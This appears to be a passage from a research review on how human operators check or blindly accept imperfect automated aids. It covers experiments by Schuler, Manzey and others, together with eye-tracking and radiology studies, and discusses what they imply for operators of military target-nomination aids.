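Schuler and Yang saw a resemblance to probability matching when they looked only at the averages. Probability matching is the habit of following advice about as often as it is right, and it is a poor strategy for someone who can't check the advice. A person who follows a 70% accurate alert at random 70% of the time will be right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases, compared with 70% for someone who always follows it.

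The individual results don't fit probability matching. There were 30 alerts in the session, or seven or eight per quarter. If all 41 students had accepted each alert with a probability of 70%, only about three would have accepted every alert in the last quarter, and almost certainly all of them would have accepted at least one. With so few alerts, a student usually had to accept every one in a quarter to be in the over-90% group. A single check out of curiosity would put them in the middle group, so some of the movement between groups may be due to chance.

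Earlier researchers had found fewer people with all-or-nothing strategies. According to Schuler, just under 10% of participants used one in a 1993 experiment by James Bliss. Manzey and colleagues found that such strategies became less common when people could check the alarms. But they classified each person by their behavior over a whole session. Someone who checked everything at first and accepted everything later would have counted as mixed, so Schuler argues that this method may have missed some all-or-nothing strategies.

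A unit's average rate of checking can mislead its commander in the same way. If half of the operators check every nomination and the rest check none, the average is 50%, the same as in a unit where every operator checks every second nomination. In the first unit, whether anyone checks a wrong nomination depends entirely on who is on duty.

### Better aids and worse aids

Schuler also combined the results of 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once with an imperfect aid. A rise of ten percentage points in positive predictive value was associated with about seven more blind acceptances and about five fewer checks per 100 alerts. A ten-point rise in negative predictive value was associated with about nine fewer checks per 100 all-clear reports. The results on checking are weak because they come from only three articles for alerts and two for all-clears.

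In this meta-analysis, checking was more common than blind compliance when fewer than about 70% of alerts were correct, and less common above that level. Schuler describes this as the point where operators switch between the two, but if many operators always check or always comply, it may just be the accuracy at which the two groups are equal in size. Schuler's inference that operators check appropriately doesn't follow from an earlier review's finding that aids less than about 70% reliable do more harm than good. The right amount of checking also depends on how much effort a check takes and how serious an error would be.

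The meta-analysis can't show whether checking declines with experience, because it compares people who used different aids and averages each person's behavior over a whole experiment.

Schuler's next experiment did follow people over time. It was the one with 125 students in five groups of 25, using aids of different accuracy. The table compares how they responded to alerts in the first and last 25 trials:

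| Alerts that were correct | Checked | Accepted unseen | Dismissed unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 66% → 59% | 26% → 6% | 8% → 36% |
| 33% | 63% → 54% | 32% → 18% | 5% → 28% |
| 46% | 85% → 65% | 15% → 29% | 0% → 5% |
| 57% | 65% → 40% | 30% → 53% | 5% → 7% |
| 67% | 65% → 44% | 34% → 54% | 2% → 2% |

With experience, students in every group checked fewer alerts. They also checked fewer all-clear reports. Students using the two best aids accepted more alerts without checking them, as in the first experiment. Those using the two worst aids dismissed more alerts without checking them and accepted fewer.

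A decline in checking can lead operators to dismiss alerts without checking them, rather than approve them, and so miss targets that the aid found. In the 18% group, a student who dismissed every alert would have been correct on about 82% of them but would have missed all eight threats that the aid correctly announced.

The group whose aid was right 46% of the time checked much more than the others. Schuler suggests that the aid's accuracy was ambiguous, which made people uncertain. That may be so, but the group whose aid was right 57% of the time checked no more than the rest, though 57% is nearly as close to an even chance. Eighteen of the 25 students in the 46% group checked nearly every alert from the start, so that group may have contained more careful people.

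### When skipping a check does no harm

Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a feedback loop that could make checking decline. When a busy operator skips a check, the aid is usually right, so the operator saves effort and sees no harm. This makes them more willing to skip the next check. Psychologists call this learned carelessness. An obvious failure of the aid can interrupt the loop by making the operator more wary.

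If operators check less after skipped checks turn out to be harmless, this effect should be stronger with a more accurate aid. When 95% of alerts are correct, an operator who skips ten checks in a row has a 60% chance of accepting no wrong alerts. When 99% are correct, the chance is 90%. Ten good outcomes are weak evidence of high accuracy, because about one operator in 18 would have such a run even if only 75% of alerts were correct. Operators who never find out which alerts were wrong are in a worse position, because every skipped check seems harmless to them.

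Learned carelessness is probably not the main reason that students in Schuler and Yang's experiment checked less. Three in ten alerts were false, and a student who accepted a false one got a detection score of zero a few seconds later. The students often saw their shortcuts fail and still took more of them. Learned carelessness seems more plausible when errors are rare or feedback is slow, as it may be in military targeting. A good test would give two groups the same aid and tell only one group when its members had accepted a wrong recommendation.

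### Learning how accurate the aid is

People may also check less as they gain experience because each check teaches them less about the aid. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a proposed model of how people work with AI assistants, includes a similar process. It assumes that people combine what they were told about an assistant's accuracy with what they observe, check more when the assistant seems less reliable, and avoid mental effort when they can.

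The results from the five groups give this explanation some support. Students with good aids moved towards accepting alerts and students with very bad aids moved towards dismissing them, so they must have learned something about their aids.

Schuler tested more directly whether students check alerts mainly to learn how accurate the aid is, by telling some of them its accuracy in advance. Three groups of 26 students used an aid that was correct in 67% of its alerts and 75% of its all-clears. One group was told these percentages, another was given the same information as frequencies, and the third was told neither. The third group's data came from the previous experiment. If the explanation were right, the informed groups should have checked less from the start. Instead, all three groups checked 65% or 66% of alerts in the first quarter. By the last quarter, the two informed groups were down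 to 40% and the uninformed group to 43%.

The informed groups seemed to change sooner. In the third quarter they checked 40% and 38% of alerts, compared with 51% in the uninformed group, but overall the groups did not differ significantly. Students may not have believed the figures until they had seen the aid at work. No one had told them how much a check would lower their tracking score, so they still had to find that out too.

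In the five-group experiment, students rated their trust in the aid after every trial. Their average trust hardly changed during the session, even though they checked less as it went on. This is surprising if growing confidence in the aid caused the decline in checking, but Schuler points out that increases in some people's trust may have cancelled out decreases in others'.

People who trust an aid less do seem to check it more often. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) gave 130 students, probably including many from Schuler's experiment, the same task with the same five levels of accuracy. The 25 "disbelievers", whose trust stayed very low, checked on 78% of trials. The largest group, 91 students whose trust rose and fell with the aid's successes and failures roughly as a statistical model predicted, checked on 51%. The disbelievers'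 tracking scores were about 130 points lower out of 1,000, and their detection scores were not significantly better. They may have checked more because they distrusted the aid, but they were also more confident in their own performance, which could be another reason.

In a longer experiment, reported in *Automation to Autonomy* (Sato, Chancey and Yamani, 2025), 75 people completed three sessions of tracking and system monitoring with a signaling system that was 70% reliable. Over time, they looked at the monitoring task less and trusted the system's performance more, whether the researchers had presented the system as ordinary automation or as something more autonomous. In an earlier conference paper, Sato, Inman and colleagues had found that people who trusted the system's performance more looked at the automated task less often.

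These findings fit the idea that people look less as they come to trust an aid, but trust and attention could both change over a series of sessions for separate reasons. Sato, Chancey and Yamani think repeated exposure can help people match their trust to what a system can do. That would be reassuring if people cut back only to a sensible level of checking, but a decline in looking doesn't show what that level is.

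### Putting effort where it pays

The scoring may explain the decline more simply. Tracking was worth twice as many points as detection, and Schuler acknowledges that checking lost students more points than intended. Students may have checked less because they discovered this, whatever they thought of the aid. That can be a rational response, as the section on costs explained.

The scores are consistent with this. In all five of Schuler's groups, students' total scores rose by 40 to 50 points between the first and last quarters, and the gain came mostly or entirely from tracking. However, practice would also have made students better at tracking. In the group whose alerts were 67% correct, students checked on about 65% of all trials in the first quarter and 48% in the last. Schuler estimates that each check loses about four points, so checking less would save about 17 points over 25 trials.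 The group's tracking score rose by 44 points, so less checking explains perhaps two-fifths of the improvement, and greater skill with the joystick probably explains much of the rest.

Flight-simulator research offers better evidence that a competing task alone can make people look less. *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust* (Sato, 2020) describes earlier experiments in which people tracked a target while an aid helped them monitor a system. When the tracking became harder, they looked at the monitoring task less and trusted the aid less. If trust alone had determined where they looked, their lower trust should have made them look at the monitoring task more.

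Operators may face the same trade-off even when no one is awarding points. If a unit judges its analysts by how many nominations they process in a shift, they will learn that checks slow them down. They could then check less each week even if their opinion of the aid stayed the same. In that case, warning them that the aid makes mistakes would probably do less to increase checking than changing how the unit judges their work.

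### Could people just be tired?

Fatigue is unlikely to explain the decline in checking in the half-hour experiments. Schuler and Yang's students took a five-minute break after trial 50. If tiredness had caused the change, blind compliance should have dropped after the break, or at least stopped rising. But it rose from 42% in the quarter before the break to 53% in the quarter after it, then hardly changed in the final quarter, when students should have been most tired. Their tracking also improved throughout.

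A longer simulation tested fatigue more directly. In a deliberately undemanding two-hour mission, 131 psychology students supervised four drones. In the harder of two surveillance tasks, an aid marked supposed enemy tanks in a picture, and the student had to decide whether the marks were correct. The enemy tanks differed only slightly from friendly ones. For half the students, about 87% of the aid's recommendations were correct, and for the others 60% were.

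The students reported much less energy and motivation by the end. On the tank task, they agreed with the aid less as time went on, especially if they had the less accurate aid, although the researchers had expected tired students to save effort by agreeing more often. Their accuracy was also below its starting level for much of the second hour, so greater care alone doesn't explain the change. Accuracy recovered in the last 15 minutes, perhaps because the students could see the mission was nearly over. After about 45 minutes, they also let more pictures expire without opening them.

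The researchers suggested that tired students treated judging the aid's advice as one more task and began to ignore the advice. The experiment measured only agreement, so it can't show how fatigue affects checking, but it suggests that tired operators won't necessarily accept whatever the aid recommends. They may neglect the work in other ways, such as leaving pictures unopened.

### From half an hour to months of service

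Not everyone checks less with experience. In Schuler's five-group experiment, the number of students who checked more than 90% of alerts fell from 59 to 45, which was still over a third of all participants. In AutoCAMS, people opened fewer unnecessary readings over time but continued to open nearly all the necessary ones.

Schuler also reanalyzed an experiment by Du and colleagues in which 60 students used each of two aids for 50 trials. With an aid whose alerts were 54% correct, students checked 68% of alerts in the first 25 trials and 69% in the next 25. With one whose alerts were 78% correct, the rate fell from 47% to 42%, a drop that could easily be chance. Among students told the second aid's predictive values, checking fell from 59% to 35%, but it rose slightly in the other two groups.

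Schuler suggests that 50 trials may have been too few for people to adapt fully. This can't be the whole explanation, because Schuler and Yang saw blind compliance rise by 13 percentage points within the first 50 trials. The students in Du and colleagues' study had all received some information about the aid's accuracy, and half the time they had already practised with the other aid. Either the information or the practice could have led them to settle on a strategy sooner.

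The effect of months of use is more uncertain. Renata and Lee, in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, note that studies of how trust develops typically last only hours or days. One of the longer experiments Schuler reviews, a warehouse simulation by Barg-Walkow and Rogers, lasted two or four days. Participants' compliance and reliance kept rising over that time, which suggests change doesn't always stop after the first half hour. But four days of simulated warehouse work is very different from a military deployment.

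Students in these experiments gained experience with an aid but remained beginners at surveillance. Analysts who work with imagery for months also become more skilled at reading it. Their checks might then take less time and reveal more errors, giving them a reason to check more. Schuler cites research in which experts were less likely than beginners to follow an imperfect aid, especially when they could do the task themselves. But analysts who rarely examine raw imagery could lose some of that skill, which would make each check less useful.

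The aid's error rate may also change during that time, for example after a software update or a move to a different region. Operators who stopped checking because they had learned the aid's accuracy would then be relying on outdated knowledge. Schuler's students did not face this problem, because each aid's accuracy stayed the same throughout the trials.

A field experiment could track how checking changes as operators gain experience. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes giving teams a checking tool at different times, in random order, and then testing how well people find errors without it. Researchers could plant known errors in the test cases. Comparing teams that had used the tool for different lengths of time would help separate the effect of experience from other workplace changes.

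Such a study would need many more than 200 cases, repeated tests or results from several teams. According to the paper's calculations, a single test with 100 wrong cases and 100 correct ones would measure detection ability only to within about 0.8 units on the paper's index, while the decline in its worked example is 0.37 units per period. Researchers could use the same design to compare new and experienced operators of a target-nomination aid, provided they also recorded who opened the imagery before deciding.

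## Can operators inspect the evidence and still miss the aid's error?

Yes, they can. In one experiment, 11 of the 18 people who followed an aid's wrong advice had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. This was the first of two experiments Manzey and colleagues ran with AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support system described earlier. Participants diagnosed faults such as leaking valves, which is very different from identifying targets. But the software logged each reading they opened, so it is easier to tell whether they failed to look or failed to notice than in most experiments with imagery.

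### The aid's first mistake

The first experiment had 56 engineering students. After a day of training, 42 of them worked with an aid and 14 without one. Over about two hours, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. The researchers had told participants that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

Most participants seemed to follow this instruction and kept opening nearly all the necessary readings. Yet when the aid made its first mistake, 18 of the 42 (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the fault correctly, so it was not too hard to diagnose. The groups were small, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

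Of the 18 students who missed the aid's error, seven had skipped some of the necessary readings and 11 had opened them all. On average, students who missed the error had not opened a significantly smaller share of the necessary readings than those who caught it. At least 31% of complete checks failed (11 of 35, assuming all 24 students who caught the error had opened every necessary reading). A supervisor who saw only the log of opened readings could not have told which students had noticed the error.

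The clearest difference was that students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than before, while the others continued at their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues infer that the others were still checking the readings out of routine but had stopped paying attention to what they showed.

This fits the data, but people may have spent the extra time because they had already noticed the error. Someone who sees an unexpectedly low gas flow will naturally study it for longer. The finding therefore doesn't show that instructing people to look longer at each reading would help them catch more errors.

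### Harder checks and more automated aids

Students checked less completely when checking took more work. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for simple faults, 93.1% for moderately complex ones and 91.1% for the hardest, which also required them to intervene in the system.

These small differences can produce larger differences in the share of complete checks. If students had skipped each step independently, they would have completed 95% of the two-step checks for simple faults but only 69% of the four-step checks for the hardest ones. They probably tended to skip several steps on the same fault, which would put the share of complete four-step checks above 69%.

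The three groups with aids got different amounts of help. One aid gave only a diagnosis, another also listed the repair steps, and the most automated one carried out the repair once the student approved it. On the hardest faults, students with the most automated aid completed fewer of the checking steps than the other groups. They usually opened the readings but skipped the interventions. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students had become used to not operating the system themselves during repairs and carried that habit into their checks. A drone operator might similarly open the existing video but not move the drone to get a second angle.

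The amount of automation made no significant difference to how many students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of 14 did so with the diagnosis-only aid, seven of 14 with the aid that listed repair steps, and five of 14 with the most automated one. But the groups were so small that the experiment could have detected only a very large difference.

Manzey and colleagues describe two earlier studies that did find an effect. In one, by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), pilots in a simulator dealt with ice on the aircraft. Wrong information harmed their decisions more when the aid recommended a response than when it only identified where the ice was. The pilots often followed the aid even though the motion they could feel contradicted it. This evidence was available without opening anything, so easier access would not have solved the problem.

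### What did they remember?

The second experiment tested what people had taken in from the readings. All 88 students used the most automated aid. For half of them, its first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before making another error at the end. For the other half, the error at the end was the first. The table shows how many students followed that final wrong diagnosis:

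| Correct diagnoses before the final error | No earlier error by the aid | Earlier error by the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both groups together | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Students who had already seen the aid fail were much less likely to follow its final error. The size of this effect is uncertain because there were only 11 mistakes in total, and an exact test gives about a 5% probability of such an uneven split by chance. In the two groups that worked for longer, students who had seen an early failure also opened more of the necessary readings (97.4%, compared with 92.0% for those who had not).

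The number of correct diagnoses before the final error did not significantly affect how many students followed the wrong diagnosis. Five of 44 followed it after 20 correct diagnoses, and six of 44 after five. The experiment therefore found no evidence that a run of good advice makes people careless, but it could easily have missed an increase of ten percentage points, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects usually develop over months and years at work.

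After the final diagnosis, the researchers questioned the students about the readings. Of the 11 who had followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it had been much lower. The fourth could not recall how two of the readings compared. Only one of the 11 knew about all the contradictory readings, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed the aid anyway.

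Nearly all the students who rejected the wrong diagnosis could recall the necessary readings. This supports the idea that people can look at a reading without taking it in, but it isn't conclusive because the students answered the questions after making their decision. A student might have seen the low flow, accepted the diagnosis, and then misremembered the reading to fit it. Those who rejected the diagnosis also had more reason to remember the reading that changed their mind.

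### Three routes to the same error

In an earlier report on the second experiment, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), used the log and the students' answers to define three routes to a commission error:

| Route | Opened all necessary readings? | Could report the contradiction? | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not looking | No | Not part of the definition | 6 |
| Looking without taking in | Yes | No | 4 |
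| Seeing but discounting | Yes | Yes | 1 |

The first experiment had no memory test, so its 11 complete but unsuccessful checks could have failed by either of the last two routes. The unchanged reading times suggest that most of these students looked without taking in what they saw. Making everyone open every necessary reading could have prevented at most seven of the 18 errors in the first experiment and at most six of the 11 in the second.

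These proportions may not apply elsewhere, even with the same simulation. In a later AutoCAMS experiment, seven of the 16 students who encountered the aid's first error during a daytime session followed the wrong diagnosis. Those seven had opened an average of 61.5% of the readings needed to check it, while the nine who caught the error had opened all of them. Incomplete checking seems to have mattered more in this experiment than in the first one by Manzey and colleagues.

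Skitka tested discounting more directly by giving people the conflicting evidence in words, so that they could not overlook it. Seventy students imagined flying a plane and had to choose which engine to shut down when the computer reported a fire in one engine but the gauges showed the other engine failing. Each student made 18 choices, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. For example, the computer might be right 50% of the time and the gauges 80%.

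On average, students showed no preference for the computer over the gauges. They generally followed whichever source was more reliable, and when the two were equally reliable they favored neither significantly. Some individuals did have a preference, and the most common patterns were to side with the computer in about 12 of the 18 choices or with the gauges in about 12.

Skitka concluded that people in the earlier flight simulation had followed wrong instructions because they failed to check other sources, not because they discounted what those sources showed. The scenarios are good evidence against a general tendency to discount gauge readings. But the students didn't have to look at the gauges, so the scenarios can't show whether people in the simulation failed to look at them or looked without taking in the readings. The students could also see how reliable each source was and had no other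 tasks, which probably made it easier to weigh the evidence sensibly.

### What newer eye-tracking studies found

In *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware*, Li, Li and Lyu (2025) used eye trackers to study how people can look at something without noticing it. They had 26 postgraduate students watch a 50-minute video of simulated air traffic. The students' main job was to count aircraft entering, landing and taking off, but they also had to record 189 written warnings, each shown for ten seconds.

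Altogether, the students failed to record about 9% of the warnings and recorded another 2% incorrectly. They never looked directly at 328, looked at 109 without recording them, and misidentified 95. The number and length of their looks at those 109 did not differ significantly from those for correctly recorded warnings. A supervisor who knew only how long a student had looked at a warning would therefore have struggled to tell whether the student had noticed it.

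Students may have noticed some of the 109 warnings too late to respond, since they tended to look at these later than at the warnings they recorded correctly. The task also differed from checking an aid's advice, because students only had to recognize each warning, not compare it with other evidence.

Li and colleagues then trained software to distinguish the four outcomes (the three kinds of failure and correct detection) from eye movements and the timing of the warnings. It achieved up to 80% precision, but it may have learned partly to recognize the act of recording a warning. Students had to use a separate part of the screen to record one. The researchers also analyzed eye movements only until the student recorded the warning, but used the full ten seconds for warnings that weren't recorded. The result therefore doesn't show that software can tell whether someone has understood what they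 are looking at.

Medical images are a closer parallel to drone video. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, tested 56 medical students and doctors. Each checked 24 chest X-rays for fluid around the lungs, with AI advice that was wrong on six. Half the participants could open a card that suggested where on the X-ray to look and what to look for.

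When the AI was wrong, participants looked at the X-ray for longer and moved their gaze between it and the advice more often. Yet they often accepted the wrong advice:

| On X-rays where the AI was wrong | No card | Card available |
|---|---|---|
| Average time looking at the X-ray | 4.3 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Gaze shifts between X-ray and advice | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 51% | 57% |

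With only two possible answers, someone guessing would reject half of the wrong advice. The paper's percentages imply that even when participants zoomed in, inspected part of the X-ray or, if they had it, opened the card, they accepted the wrong advice about 40% of the time without the card and 33% with it. More inspection was therefore associated with only slightly better decisions, and the researchers did not treat the improvement as evidence that the card worked.

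The experiment can't show why people missed the errors. The researchers left out the most obvious cases, and no group read the X-rays without advice, so some of the images may have been too hard. The correct answers came from labels in a public dataset, not from a new diagnosis, and a few of those labels could be wrong.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), dermatologists made an average of 19.6 fixations (pauses of the gaze) when they disagreed with a classifier and 14.2 when they agreed. The AutoCAMS students similarly spent more time on readings when they caught the aid's error. In both studies, looking more may have led people to disagree with the software, or they may have looked more because they already had doubts.

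In intensive care, by contrast, doctors caught most unsafe advice without looking much more at the patient's data. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 doctors to choose drug doses for six simulated patients, then showed them an AI's recommended doses. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 19 doctors whose gaze the researchers could record fixated on the AI's screen 37% more often when its advice was unsafe, but did not fixate significantly more often on the patient's chart or monitor.

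The doctors had already examined the patient and chosen a dose, so they could compare the advice with their own plan. The unsafe doses were also extreme. An operator who studied the imagery before seeing the aid's verdict may likewise not need to look again, and researchers who counted only looks after the verdict would wrongly conclude that this operator had not checked.

In the same experiment, a researcher playing a nurse challenged each doctor's decision on one unsafe recommendation. Two junior doctors who had decided to stop the recommendation then accepted it, which may be an example of discounting under social pressure.

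These studies leave a gap in the evidence on boxes drawn over images. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026) tracked three people reading chest X-rays with simulated software marks, some of them false, but it limited its main analysis to the correct marks and did not evaluate how the readers behaved when a mark was false.

### When the picture doesn't settle the question

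In AutoCAMS, a complete check always showed whether the aid was wrong. But an operator looking at a blurred vehicle may find only weak evidence against the aid, so it can be reasonable to keep trusting it.

Suppose 95% of an aid's alerts are correct, and the operator sees a shape on the video that is four times as likely to come from a timber lorry as from a launcher. The odds that the object is a launcher fall from 19:1 to 19:4, or an 83% probability. An operator who notices the contrary evidence and still believes the aid is therefore probably right, whereas students who did the same in AutoCAMS were always wrong.

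The operator should reject the recommendation even though the aid is probably right that the object is a launcher. If a wrong acceptance loses 100 and a wrong rejection loses 10, as in the earlier example, accepting would lose about 17 on average and rejecting about 8. Researchers would need to know how much the image revealed, how reliable the aid was and how harmful each kind of error would be before they could call an acceptance improper discounting.

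It is also harder to tell when an operator has looked at the evidence without taking it in. An operator who watches the video and doesn't notice that the launcher is a lorry may have been inattentive, or the image may have been too poor for anyone to tell. The best way to separate these explanations is to show the same images to similar people without the aid, as Manzey and colleagues did with their unaided group. If 93% of unaided people recognized the lorry, as with the AutoCAMS fault, poor images would not explain most of the errors made with the aid. If only half recognized it, poor images could explain many of them.

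Wrong advice can have a large effect when images are hard to judge. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

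The radiologists had to look at the mammograms to rate them, so a failure to look probably doesn't explain their errors. The results can't distinguish between the other two explanations. They also compare wrong suggestions with correct ones, not with unaided reading. Correct suggestions probably helped, so the difference overstates the harm done by the wrong ones.

Researchers can also study discounting by asking people for an answer before showing them the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of software for pathologists, describes a measure of how often wrong advice makes someone abandon a correct answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* used the same approach with aircraft, where any wrong advice that contradicted a participant's first answer must have contradicted a correct one.

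This measure works best when people's first answers are based on what they saw. The civilians in the aircraft experiment did little better than guessing in practice, so some of their switches probably replaced lucky guesses. Asking people how sure they are and what feature they based their answer on would help distinguish lucky guesses from sound judgments.

An operator can also examine the marked object properly and overlook something else. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times larger than an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists did not notice it.

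The radiologists missed a gorilla that was unrelated to their task, whereas the AutoCAMS students missed exactly the kind of contradiction they were looking for. The radiologists' error is more like that of the operator in the earlier example, who correctly confirms a launcher but overlooks the farm worker beside it. That could happen even in a clear image.

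## What makes operators check more?

People check more after they have seen the aid make a mistake, when they can access the evidence, and when they have less other work to do. Telling them that the aid can be wrong has a weaker effect. But more checking doesn't always catch more errors, and one useful intervention worked by stopping people from making checks that rarely found anything.

Only three of the experiments below involved looking for people or dangerous objects: one in drone photographs, one in X-rays of baggage, and one in video from drones on a search mission. The others used a hiring task, a choice between vehicles, AutoCAMS or the simulated chemical plant, so their results are less certain to apply to target recommendations.

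### Seeing the aid fail in training

Bahner and colleagues tested whether experiencing an aid's errors makes people more careful than being told that it can make errors. They trained 23 engineering students on AutoCAMS with ten faults. For one group, the aid failed to announce two of the ten, and the experimenter gave the students feedback on which faults they had detected. For the other group, the aid announced all ten. The experimenter warned both groups that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it.

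In the 100-minute session that followed, the students who had experienced missed alarms opened about 19 readings a minute while the aid was silent, compared with 14 in the group that had only heard a warning. When the aid then failed to announce a fault, 18% of the students who had experienced missed alarms overlooked it until the cabin was in a critical state, compared with 80% of the other group.

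At the second missed alarm, the figures were 18% and 22%. The second group seems to have learned about as much from one missed alarm during the session as the first group had learned from the training. The training therefore helped mainly by letting students make their first mistake where it did no harm. This could matter more in targeting, because an operator who never finds out that the aid missed a launcher can't learn from the miss on the job.

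Experiencing missed alarms during training did not make students check the aid's diagnoses more. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who caught the error had opened 89% of the relevant readings on the earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed the wrong diagnosis. With 11 or 12 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit of the training.

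In an earlier AutoCAMS experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, students who had received wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard a warning, but they did not open more readings while the aid was silent. Such experience can also reduce errors. In a later experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, students who had already seen one wrong diagnosis rarely followed another.

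A course for operators of a target-recognition aid would need to include both false marks and missed targets. An operator who had practised only with false marks might learn to open the video behind every mark but not search the ground the aid left unmarked.

### Access to the evidence and time to use it

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of 256 students in the simulated chemical plant. In each experiment, five groups worked with alarms that were correct between 10% and 90% of the time.

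In the first experiment, students had no way to check an alarm. In the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were correct, 16 of the 35 students ignored at least nine in ten alarms in the second half of the experiment. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, in which people stop responding to alarms because so many have been false.

In the second experiment, letting students open the heat image almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect. Checking became the most common response in every group except the one whose alarms were 90% correct. Students checked almost all alarms even when nine in ten were false.

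Students were more willing to risk acting on a false alarm than to risk ignoring a real one, even though both errors lost the same number of points. When 90% of alarms were correct, they most often accepted an alarm without checking it. When 10% were correct, they could have dismissed alarms without checking at the same 10% risk of error, but hardly anyone did. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people may find it more acceptable to make a mistake by following an aid than by ignoring it. This habit would be dangerous in an operator who approves strikes, because following a false nomination may be the worse mistake.

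Checking also led students to miss faults. Students whose alarms were 90% correct made the right decision on only 87% of them, although they would have reached 90% by accepting every alarm. A check always revealed the truth, so they can only have fallen below 90% by leaving some alarms unanswered, and most of those alarms would have been correct. Each alarm expired after five seconds unless the student responded, and a check took about eight seconds, so students were probably still checking one alarm when the next expired. A drone operator who checks every mark in a busy period could miss real targets in the same way.

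The students also had less time for their other task. In the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were correct, they completed about 61 orders for chemicals per 13-minute block, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Manzey and colleagues describe the students as "over-checking", which seems too strong. Each order earned 1.5 points, so the 14 lost orders were worth 21 points. If students made about 45 checks in a block, they lost roughly half a point per check. A wrong decision about an alarm left a student four points worse off than a right one, so students who ignored an alarm with a 10% chance of being correct lost 0.4 points on average. At that rate, checking came close to breaking even, and it was clearly worthwhile when 30% or 50% of alarms were correct.

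In the third experiment, a check took 14 seconds instead of eight, and students checked only slightly less. The fourth went back to the eight-second check but gave students a third task, which reduced checking more. Students now accepted most alarms without checking them when 70% were correct, and ignored most when 10% were correct. They also checked fewer all-clear reports. When 93% of these were correct, students checked only about 9% of them, compared with about 40% in the second experiment.

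These results suggest that an armed force that wants more checks would gain more from giving each operator fewer things to do than from making each check a few seconds shorter. The evidence isn't conclusive, because different people took part in each experiment and the researchers tried only two lengths of check. Every check in the experimental task also caught any error there was, whereas checks of blurred drone video can miss errors.

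### Telling operators how accurate the aid is

Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, examined which figures about an aid help an operator most. In this drone experiment, mentioned earlier, 60 students searched photographs for people with each of two aids. Each student received one of three kinds of information: the aid's overall accuracy, its predictive values, or its hit rate and correct rejection rate (the share of harmless cases in which it stays silent).

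The results below are for the less accurate aid, whose alerts were correct 54% of the time and whose silences were correct 92% of the time:

| Information given | Alerts accepted unseen | Silences left unchecked | Correct decisions about threats | Tracking score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 32% | 47% | 84% | 6.7 |
| Predictive values | 18% | 84% | 86% | 7.0 |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 33% | 38% | 85% | 6.0 |

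Students who knew the predictive values left far more silences unchecked than the other students did. The differences between the groups in how they handled alerts and how accurately they detected threats were small enough to be due to chance.

The other groups' extra checks found very little. In a block of 50 trials, the less accurate aid was silent 26 times, and two of those silences were missed threats. Students who knew only the hit and correct rejection rates checked about 12 more silences than those who knew the predictive values. Those 12 checks would uncover about one threat on average, and each took time away from tracking. Knowing the predictive values therefore helped students choose what to check, even though they checked less overall. If a missed threat could kill someone, the extra 12 checks might still be worth making.

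Operators would probably have earned the most points by never checking the system's silences. Checking a silence would win back an average of only 0.4 points from a missed threat, and Schuler later estimated that each check lost far more than that in tracking points. Du and colleagues instead suggest that operators should ideally leave 92% of silences unchecked, because 92% were correct.

A drawback of predictive values is that someone has to recalculate them for each place where the aid is used, because the values depend on how common targets are there.

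### Showing the aid's confidence in each case

An aid can also indicate how confident it is in each recommendation. This should help a busy operator decide which ones to check. In one part of the X-ray experiment by Zhou, the aid used four messages instead of two. With the 90% reliable aid, the messages for every 100 bags were as follows:

| Message | Bags | Bags with a forbidden item | Aid's errors |
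|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 27 | 24 | 3 |
| Warning | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Possible safe | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Safe | 57 | 1 | 1 |

Six of the aid's ten errors were among the 16 bags with the two less confident messages. A screener who had time to check only 16 bags, and whose checks were always correct, would catch six errors by checking those bags and one or two by choosing bags at random.

In practice, students using the 90% reliable aid did worse with four messages than with two. With four, they scored 1.87 on a standard measure of how well someone distinguishes dangerous bags from safe ones. The aid alone scored 2.56, so they would have done better to copy it. With two messages, they did slightly better than the aid alone. At the two lower levels of reliability, the number of messages made no significant difference.

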